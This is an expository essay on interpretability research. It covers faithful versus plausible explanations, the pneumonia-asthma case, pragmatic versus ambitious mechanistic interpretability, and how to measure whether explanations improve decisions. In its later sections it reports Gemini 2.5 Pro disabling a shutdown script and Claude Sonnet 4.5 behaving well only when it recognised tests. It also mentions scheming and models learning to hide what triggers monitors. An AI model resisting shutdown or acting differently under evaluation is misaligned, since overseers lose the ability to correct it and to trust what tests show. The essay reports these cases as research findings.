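# Human-oriented and model-oriented goals in explaining AI systems

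## Two things an explanation of a model can be for

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. People who rely on those outputs often cannot see why the model produced them. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, try to explain why.

In a well-known example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Such estimates are meant to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than otherwise similar patients without it.

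### The asthma pattern

The pattern dated from the mid-1990s, when a large project compared several kinds of model on pneumonia records. Neural networks, which pass the input through more layers of arithmetic than a person can follow, predicted best. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on AUC, the chance that a model rates a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, scored 0.77. A third method was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

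The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would therefore send patients with asthma home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The team decided against using the neural networks on patients because of a pattern found in a different model, the rule learner. Nobody had found the asthma pattern by inspecting the networks themselves. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had learned it, the networks surely had too, and that they might also have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed.

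The 2015 model removes the need for that inference. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which computes a patient's risk as a sum:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that training fits to the records. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, and β₀ sets the average. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death, close to the overall rate among the 14,199 patients in the data, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Since the prediction is just this sum, graphing every term describes the computation exactly. Using this form did not reduce accuracy, as the model's AUC was about 0.86, against 0.84 for logistic regression on the same records.

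The graphs showed the asthma effect at once. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspect has the same cause. The 1990s project had missed both of these other effects. According to the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it missed the chest pain effect because its rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain.

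Suppose a doctor has an asthmatic patient with a low score. The graph correctly shows that the model subtracted something for asthma. But the doctor needs to know whether to trust this score for this patient, and that depends on a fact about intensive care that she has to supply herself. Discussing a second model, for hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues say that the model is not causal and that human experts must infer the reasons behind the patterns. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that once hospitals use the score for triage, asthmatic patients receive less aggressive care, and the pattern that made the score accurate disappears.

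The graph also doesn't determine how the model should be fixed. An expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the first option on a later pneumonia model and calls it conservative, because it only raises asthmatic patients' risk to the average, and one might argue that their risk should be higher. The case is good evidence that experts can use an exact display to find and remove a fault. It is weaker evidence about bedside decisions, since Caruana and colleagues did not run a trial comparing doctors' admission decisions with and without the graphs.

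### Two goals, and the difference between faithful and plausible

The doctor's need and the graph's accuracy correspond to two goals. The human-oriented goal is to improve what a person decides, predicts or learns, so evidence about it comes from what people do with the explanation. The model-oriented goal is to describe correctly how the model produces its output, which has to be checked against the model.

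Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, developers might train a second model on reasons written by people, then use it to explain the first model's outputs. The text will read well, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it reflects what the first model computed.

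The model-oriented goal requires explanations to be faithful. The human-oriented goal requires them to support appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Plausibility is the wrong measure for the human-oriented goal. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as the power to convince someone of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. By this definition, an explanation that convinces a doctor to accept a wrong score is highly plausible, even though it makes her decision worse.

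An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. In an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a text model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Their performance improves even though every highlight is false as a statement about the model. Better user performance is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, because any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce it.

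Their other example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, she may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case of all. But an explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Rather than require perfect faithfulness, they would have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or kinds of input, and say when that is enough for its intended use.

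### What explanations refer to

Many explanations are feature attributions. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a patient's age, a word or a pixel, and an attribution gives each feature a number for how far it pushed a particular output up or down. In an additive model, these numbers are the terms the model adds together. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues gave one patient a 93% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. The patient's 40 inpatient visits contributed 0.31 to the log odds, and the 19 visits in the last twelve months contributed another 0.30. A neural network has no such separate terms, so an attribution method has to estimate each feature's contribution. The estimate can be fragile, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may yield a very different map of the pixels that matter.

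Other explanations use the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from those of the layer before it. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes a method that Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses to link activations to human concepts. Researchers collect pictures of striped things, feed them to an image classifier and use its activations to derive a direction that represents "striped". They can then check whether the classifier's output "zebra" is sensitive to that direction.

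A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to respond to, including any instructions. Post-training is further training that turns a model that has learned next-word prediction into an assistant, often using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Both the prompt and post-training reflect human choices that shape the output, so explaining the output may partly mean explaining those choices.

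### How the distinction developed

Lipton observed early on that papers claimed their models were interpretable without saying what the word meant. When he collected their reasons for wanting interpretability, he found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some researchers wanted grounds for trust, others wanted hypotheses about causes in the world, and others wanted a way to check for discrimination. In his view, these reasons all stem from a mismatch between the score that training optimises and what matters when the model is used. In the asthma case, for example, the model predicted deaths in the records well but would have made bad admission decisions.

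Lipton also distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model after training. Post-hoc explanations can help without revealing any mechanism. For instance, a diagnostic model might point a doctor to similar past cases. People explain themselves this way too, and the process by which a person makes a decision may differ from the one by which she explains it. Journalists and social scientists had shown that admissions decisions which colleges attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience could reproduce this problem at scale. He asked authors to fix a clear objective and show that their explanations meet it. Later proponents of "actionable" interpretability made this demand more specific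 by asking which action an explanation should make possible.

How would one show it? Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the available tests into three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users on their real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, and the researcher looks at whether they catch more errors. An important comparison is how much explanations from other people would have helped.
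- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. They may choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. Some formal property, such as how few features a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model in question.

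These levels run from realistic but demanding to abstract but easy to run, and they do not correspond exactly to the two goals. When a volunteer picks the better of two explanations, the choice measures plausibility, which neither goal requires. The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, causes more confusion. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language, treats it as a check on how well an explanation reflects the model. But the examples that Doshi-Velez and Kim give include sparsity, which measures simplicity, and a simple explanation of a network may be quite wrong. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone what the researchers measured. The survey also found that researchers in its field rarely carried out application-grounded evaluation, because it takes so much time and applies only to one use.

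Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, later divided explanation by audience into two cultures. "BLUE" explanation serves a model's final users and centres on values such as fairness and trust, while "RED" explanation serves developers who want to explore a model and find its faults. They argue that the RED culture has received too little attention. Their split resembles the one between human-oriented and model-oriented goals, but the two do not match exactly, because a developer looking for a bug also has a decision to make and, like a patient, needs an explanation she can understand. The expert who deleted the asthma term would belong to both cultures.

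Kim's picture of two overlapping spaces gives a reason why the goals diverge. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Kim co-authored, describes this picture. H stands for the concepts and knowledge that people have, and M for those that a machine has. Some lie in both, some only in H, and some only in M, a region written as M − H. The usual example from M − H is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised Lee and the commentators. An explanation in familiar words has to draw on H. If what drove the output lies outside H, those words will misdescribe it, however sensible they sound.

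Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further, expecting that even the concepts people and models seem to share differ on close inspection. They cite a unit in an OpenAI network whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. Researchers called it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that it stands for what people mean by sentiment. They propose training new words for machine concepts, including one for a language model's own notion of a good answer. The overlap between human and machine concepts has grown as models have improved, which is a reason to doubt their premise, but they reply that it will shrink again with systems that have superhuman abilities.

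### Four combinations

Faithfulness and usefulness can occur together or separately, which gives four cases.

| | Useful to the person | Not useful to the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The asthma graph of Caruana and colleagues: an expert sees a dangerous term and removes it | The complete record of a neural network's calculations, which Hewitt and colleagues judge insufficient for understanding |
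| **Not faithful** | The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine: false about the model, yet users do better with them | The reoffending prediction that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine: a judge relies on a convincing but false account |

The two cases in the lower row are thought experiments. A study reported by AIhub gives the useful one some support. Participants in a computer game cooked meals against the clock while a machine gave them advice. Advice that included its purpose, such as chopping tomatoes for the pasta sauce, still helped after the researchers added noise to it. The result is only suggestive, because noisy advice is not quite the same as a false account of the machine's computation.

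Where an explanation belongs in the table also depends on who is reading it. The complete record of a network's calculations is useless to a doctor but may be just what an engineer needs to trace a numerical error. The asthma graph would be of little use to someone who did not know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

Complex models can also reach the upper left cell, where the two goals coincide. Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a superhuman level, for directions representing concepts that accounted for its plans. They kept the concepts that contained something absent from human games and that they could teach to another AI system, then turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found its preferred moves more often than before. With four players and a before-and-after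 comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. Still, the study looked for evidence in both the program and the players, since neither an accurate description of AlphaZero nor an improvement in the grandmasters' play would have established the other.

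## Choosing the goal and stating it so that it can fail

Anyone who builds or reviews an explanation can write down its goal before seeing any results. Five entries are enough to state it, and their order matters because each one narrows the options for the next.

1. Name the audience. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, match audiences to what they can use: doctors need explanations in terms of medical facts, developers need analyses of single data points or ways to change behaviour, and auditors need summaries of the whole system.
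2. Name the decision or the scientific claim at stake. A decision calls for the human-oriented goal, and a claim about how the model computes its output calls for the model-oriented one.
3. Choose the measure. For a decision, it is how well people decide. For a claim, it is something observable about the model that would come out differently if the claim were false.
4. Name the simplest rival method, meaning whatever the audience could do without the explanation. Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve".
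5. Write down the result that would count as failure, and do so before running the test.

### One network, specified twice

Suppose a hospital has a neural network, trained on records like those in the asthma case, that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of dying. For each patient, a separate tool lists how much each fact in the record raised or lowered the predicted risk.

A clinician has to decide whom to admit, and the measure is how often she decides correctly. Senior doctors with the full notes would have to judge who needed a hospital bed. The record of who died can't be used for this, because intensive care kept the asthmatic patients alive. Her decisions about patients whom the network scored wrongly need to be counted separately, since a list that only made her follow the network more often would improve her other decisions but make these worse. The simplest alternative to the list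 is to show the score alone, with a printed warning that it runs too low for people with asthma.

A developer wants to know whether the network has picked up other patterns like the asthma one. She interprets the tool's output as a claim that the network's score depends on the listed facts by the listed amounts. If the output shows that asthma lowered the log odds by 0.8, then deleting asthma from the record and running the network again should raise them by about 0.8, which would move a patient from a 10% risk to about 20%. The simplest alternative to the tool is a short script that changes each entry in turn and records the change in the score. The script will catch any effect that a single entry has on its own, so the tool is worth having only if it also finds harmful patterns that the script misses, such as one that appears only when two facts occur together.

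| | Clinician | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision or claim | Whether to admit this patient | The score depends on these facts by these amounts |
| Measure | Correct admissions, with wrongly scored patients counted separately | Change in the score when one or more entries change |
| Simplest rival | The score with a printed warning about asthma | A script that changes each entry in turn |
| Failure | No more correct decisions than with the warning, or more errors where the score is wrong | The score does not move as listed, or the tool finds no harmful pattern beyond the script's |

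The tool could pass the developer's test but fail the clinician's, because even with an accurate list, the clinician would still have to work out why asthma lowers the score. The printed warning might pass the clinician's test, though it doesn't describe how the network computes. If the developer must also decide whether to release the network, that decision needs its own specification.

### Judging explanations by the actions they enable

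Orgad and colleagues want the field to adopt a standard of this kind. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some aim outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight, such as removing bad training data or overriding a model's advice.

Orgad and colleagues rate work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes the action it recommends, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Early work that described certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values rates low on both, since it recommended nothing specific. Later researchers used the same picture to edit individual facts in a model's weights and showed that the edits worked,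 so their work rates high on both. Some proposals describe a concrete action that nobody has tested. Orgad and colleagues also rate the AlphaZero chess study high on validation, although only four players took part, so a high rating does not guarantee strong evidence.

Under their checklist, researchers should define a goal, identify an audience and propose concrete actions. They should then try each action themselves, where possible in realistic settings with large models, and judge it by its outcomes. The action should beat standard methods such as rewording the prompt or further training, work in other settings, leave the model's other abilities intact and give the audience something useful. The checklist covers most of the five entries above, but researchers following it need not say beforehand what result would count against them.

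Actionability covers both human-oriented and model-oriented goals. When the action is a change to the model, Orgad and colleagues ask for a faithful explanation, tested by intervening on the parts it names. When a user acts on the explanation, they ask whether it helps people do their task better. They also want explanations to be understandable, and note that researchers often measure this for non-experts by plausibility, which can't replace testing task performance.

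#### How weak is the uptake?

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability has had little practical effect so far. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. This figure reflects reviewers' opinions and is weak evidence of whether anyone later used the papers. A 2024 citation study by Mosbach and colleagues, which Orgad and colleagues also cite, gives more direct evidence. It found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and that most of the citations do not credit the papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Citations may still undercount practical use, because an engineer can use an idea in a product without citing anything.

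Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls the charge unfair and lists counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method to find a leading image classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different family of language models. His list shows that interpretability research does get used, but not how often. Orgad and colleagues also list successes but say these are a small fraction of the literature, so the two accounts are compatible.

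### The dispute over full understanding

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through its weights and activations. Its most ambitious goal is complete reverse engineering, or recovering the whole algorithm that training has encoded in the weights. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue this goal, but announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had changed course.

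The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't study future models directly, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks the goal. They try the simplest methods first, which may not involve the model's internals.

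The team's work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few components at a time, in the hope that each component stands for one concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them and tracked how accurately the components rebuilt the activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a given error meant. The team learned more from concrete predictions. It had expected classifiers built on these components to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The components were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has any information about the person or place in a question.

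The team cites work at Anthropic on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a success. The model's rate of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers calculated the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, and subtracted this difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, but this simple subtraction worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

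In another case, the researchers did not need to examine the model's internals. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They then added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time.

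#### The case for ambition

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends reverse engineering by comparing it to using a debugger. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing out a few values gets small and possibly misleading clues, while a debugger shows the program's whole state and exposes wrong assumptions all at once. Gao thinks a full account of a model's mechanism would help in the same way when its outward behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when it may be scheming against its developers. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

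Gao agrees that research needs measurable progress and says that his programme has it. A circuit is the set of components in a network that produces a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers found a circuit for a simple grammatical task that included more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao and his colleagues explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained their models from scratch to be simple inside, so the comparison is less exact, though Gao expects the method to extend to existing models. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests that he and others can think of.

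One reader who replied to Gao doubted that the goal makes sense. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it could overturn the answer, and a large model contains more detail than anyone can check. The reader saw little difference between pragmatists and reverse engineers who settle for reasonable confidence. Another reader saw a different advantage in the ambitious goal. Training a model against a warning signal rewards it for hiding whatever triggers the signal, and a deeper account of the mechanism might be harder to evade.

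Much of the appeal of ambitious interpretability is the assurance it might offer. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work might produce guarantees, for instance that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what pragmatic work could offer instead. Google DeepMind's team does not promise guarantees. It considers near-complete reverse engineering out of reach for now and unnecessary for making AI safer.

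#### Curiosity and proxy tasks

Other critics object to choosing a use in advance. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds to Nanda with the history of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will lead to useful insights. A reader of the Google DeepMind post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

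Google DeepMind's team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But it thinks too many researchers already prefer this approach, and advises them to set a time limit on exploration in advance, then look for a proxy task that could prove them wrong. The team aims for two weeks in its own work but says the right length varies. By the team's account, the main success it cites, the Sonnet work, began without a proxy task, when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Lindsey finds proxy tasks helpful as a final check but less so during the research. This supports requiring a test before researchers accept an explanation, but gives little reason to require one before they start exploring.

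### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes an explanation method as a function that takes a model f, a population of inputs D and sometimes one particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers, F(f, D, x), much as the mean reduces a large dataset to one number. This description covers accuracy and fairness measures as well as feature attributions. It does not guarantee that the numbers are faithful or useful, so someone has to establish that separately.

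Bordt and colleagues say a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an ordinary concept and the link between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation meets this standard because it answers the question "What would have to change for the prediction to be different?" They think feature attributions mostly fail to meet it. Attributions are supposed to show which features matter, but different methods give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

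A small calculation shows how this can mislead the developer. SHAP, a popular attribution method, gives feature i the number

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [E(f | x_S, xᵢ) − E(f | x_S)]

where S runs over every subset of the other features, the weights w(S) add up to 1, and E(f | x_S) is the model's average output for people who share those features with the patient. Suppose the network subtracts 0.8 for asthma and ignores everything else, including whether the patient has an inhaler. One patient in ten has asthma, and in these records exactly the same people have inhalers. The average output is then −0.08. Among people with asthma it is −0.8, and among people with inhalers it is also −0.8, because they are the same people. With two features there are two subsets, each with weight ½, so for a patient with asthma:

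φ(asthma) = ½(−0.8 + 0.08) + ½(−0.8 + 0.8) = −0.36

The same calculation gives the inhaler −0.36, although deleting it from the record would not change the score. Deleting asthma would change the score by 0.8, more than twice the amount listed. The numbers correctly measure how much we learn about the score from each fact. But the developer asked what the network uses, so the tool would rightly fail her specification.

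Even with an exact display, a reader can answer only some questions about a model. From the graphs of an additive model like the one in the asthma case, a reader can tell how the prediction would change if an input changed, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use. Bordt and colleagues would measure that directly with a fairness statistic. They extend the argument to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers look for a statistic that reveals something about one model. After choosing a statistic, the researchers still have to say what question it answers.

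On the main opposing view, explanations are like the reasons people give for their actions, and could bring trust or general understanding as a colleague's reasons sometimes do. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial and doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust. They also expect most explanations to help mainly experts, since even scientists regularly misread statistics as simple as the p-value. Counterfactual explanations are an exception, because people can read them without training. Their argument is by analogy, and a trial built on the clinician's specification could show that it is wrong for a particular tool.

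### Usefulness without understanding, and understanding without use

An action can work even when nobody understands the model, as when changing the prompt ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown. That may be enough for someone who has to make a decision. Problems arise when people treat the useful result as a finding about the model.

The 8% figure for Sonnet shows how easily this happens. We can take it as the rate when the model does not suspect a test only if the subtraction removed that suspicion and little else. Google DeepMind's team notes that the subtracted activations may also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the subtraction itself caused some of the misbehaviour. The team doubts this but calls it important to check. Checking it means finding out what the subtraction does inside the model, which is a model-oriented question. A rough understanding of the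 model was enough to change its behaviour, but interpreting the new rate requires a better one.

Orgad and colleagues argue that a working application is evidence that the insight behind it is real. This is reasonable when the application depends on the mechanism the insight describes. If researchers change the component that supposedly holds a fact, and the model's answer about that fact changes while unrelated answers stay the same, the claim about the component has passed a test. Better decisions by users are much weaker evidence, because false highlights could also improve them.

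The opposite worry is that researchers will describe mechanisms for years without learning whether their descriptions are right. The year that Google DeepMind's team spent on sparse autoencoders supports this worry somewhat. However, researchers can test a claim even if it has no practical use. The team accepts any prediction that could turn out false as a test, and gives an example from its own research. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. Researchers test Gao's circuits in a similar way, by replacing everything outside the circuit with average values and checking whether the behaviour remains.

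So both sides accept tests by intervention but disagree about how much success on them matters. Google DeepMind's team would judge reverse engineering by what it achieves on tasks, whereas Gao counts a more faithful circuit as progress in itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay by Yogesh, objects to the pragmatic standard and calls the approach "quietly broken".

In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations and prefer none of the six overall. They recommend pragmatic work for immediate safety measures and ambitious work for guaranteeing the long-term absence of harmful behaviour. They rate ambitious work high on robustness to deception and low on scalability. The robustness rating is best read as describing what the programme would offer if it succeeded, since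 they also say that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not carry over to the largest models. They also report that prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that alter a model's internals, so a specification for a language model should usually include prompting as a rival.

A developer who needs to show that a harmful behaviour is absent cannot yet rely on a complete account of the mechanism. She can instead make a narrower claim, such as that removing one component stops the behaviour on a stated set of prompts, and state how often the behaviour would still have to occur for her to abandon the claim.

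## How to measure whether an explanation improves decisions

The clinician's specification asks whether a list of reasons helps her admit the right patients. A researcher can test this by giving people different kinds of help with the same cases, assigning the help at random, and marking their decisions. The full experiment has four conditions, or arms:

- people decide alone
- the model decides alone, which takes no participants
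- people decide with the model's advice
- people decide with the advice and an explanation of it

Comparing people who receive the model's advice with people working alone measures the effect of the advice. Comparing them with the model alone shows whether they do better than they would by always following its advice. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, so we also compare people who receive only the advice with people who receive the same advice and an explanation on the same cases. Any difference beyond chance between these two groups comes from the explanation.

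In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. Participants who worked alone got 46% right, those who saw recommendations from a simulated AI got 68%, and those who also saw explanations got 74%. Without the group that saw only recommendations, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points, when 22 of those came from the recommendations. The researchers had set the simulated AI to be right 75% of the time, so even the group with explanations did no better than someone who always agreed with it.

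The remaining six points are statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test treats about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

Some researchers show each participant the AI's help in stages instead of using separate groups. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes one such study, which separates the effects of the prediction and the explanation within a single decision. Staging needs fewer people, but it can change the behaviour being studied. In earlier work that Buçinca and colleagues cite, people performed best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. A clinician who sees the score as soon as she opens the record may behave differently from one who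 must first write down her own view.

The clinician's specification also named a rival, the printed warning about asthma, which needs an arm of its own.

### Scoring the decisions

Whether a gain of six points is large depends on the largest gain possible. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to work out that maximum. They describe a task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a scoring rule u(a, s), which gives the points for taking action a when the true state is s.

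In one example, a physician decides whether to do an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when the probability of disease is above ε, which means above 50% if ε is 0.5 and above 20% if ε is 0.2. Choosing the scoring rule means deciding how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed disease.

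The starting point is a rational agent who knows only the prior. This imaginary decision-maker knows how common the disease is but sees nothing about the patient, so the best available policy is to take the same action every time:

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

At the other extreme is an ideal agent who sees all the information X about each case and knows exactly how it relates to the disease:

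R_X = E over x of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] }

Suppose 30% of patients have the disease and ε is 0.5. The agent who knows only the prior never does a biopsy and scores 0.5. Suppose also that the records place 40% of patients in a group with a 60% risk and the other 60% in a group with a 10% risk. The ideal agent does biopsies only in the high-risk group and scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. Even perfect use of the records gains only 0.04, so no explanation of them could help a sensible physician much.

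Guo and colleagues define three values from such scores. R_H is the score of an ideal agent who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation and makes the best use of them. B is people's average score with the explanation, and B₀ is their average score without it.

| Value of the explanation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R_X − R_∅ | The most that good use of the case information could add to knowing the prior |
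| Human-complementary | R_X − R_H | The part of the available information that people's decisions do not already contain |
| Behavioural | B − B₀ | The change in people's average score when they get the explanation |

Only the behavioural value, the difference between the last two arms of the experiment, measures whether the explanation worked. The theoretical value is the same for every explanation of a given task. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers can calculate the value before recruiting anyone and drop a task that leaves no room for improvement. On a set of hospital records with chest X-rays, they put the theoretical value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from the prior alone.

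The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than the agent who knows only the prior. Guo and colleagues treat that as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the prior might have helped as much. The meal study came close to this problem, since participants working alone scored 46% on yes-or-no questions, where always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%.

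The framework needs a known right answer for every case, and its benchmarks are estimates. If every X-ray in the data is unique, an agent could score perfectly by memorising them. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases, which makes the benchmark depend on the grouping. The physician may also know things that the data leave out. In that case X understates what is possible, so Guo and colleagues add people's own decisions to X. When there is no agreed scoring rule, they repeat the calculation for many rules, each with a different threshold for acting, and report the lowest value.

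### How redundant information can still help

Let Ŷ be the model's prediction and Z the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that for the ideal agent,

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

so the explanation adds nothing. An explanation method computes Z from the input and the prediction, and someone who has both and can use them perfectly already has whatever Z contains. The proof assumes that the decision-maker sees everything the model saw. If the list mentioned a blood test that was missing from the clinician's screen, it would give even an ideal agent something new.

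Anyone who expects an explanation to help is therefore assuming that people don't use the available information perfectly. Guo and colleagues describe some ways this happens. Some people misperceive the facts, like a clinician who skims a long record and misses the word "asthma". A short list of the reasons for a prediction is easier to read than the record, so it may help her recover what she missed. Others have accurate beliefs but choose inconsistently, perhaps because they are short of time. They can check the listed reasons against what they know, which can help them judge whether this prediction is right.

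Someone who doesn't know how the records or the predictions relate to the disease can't make that check. The explanation would help this person only if it stated outright how likely the prediction is to be correct.

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two published experiments and got very different results. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals for real and random highlights overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words the model used. This is a good reason to include a sham explanation arm in any study meant to show that the content of an explanation helps.

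In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this failure, though they made the calculation after seeing the results.

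### Measuring appropriate reliance

Accuracy alone can hide a change in how people use advice. In an invented example with 200 yes-or-no cases, the model is right in 160 and wrong in 40. Without explanations, people follow 144 of the correct answers and reject 12 of the wrong ones, so they get 156 cases right, or 78%. With explanations, they follow 152 and reject 6, so they get 158 right, or 79%.

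If each correct decision scores one point, the explanation's behavioural value is 0.01. Yet people now accept 34 of the model's 40 mistakes, up from 28. Accuracy rose only because people became more willing to agree with a model that was usually right.

Suppose the hospital then uses the same system on different patients. The model is right in only 120 of 200 cases, and people follow and reject its advice at the same rates as before.

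| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy when the model is right in 160 of 200 | 78% | 79% |
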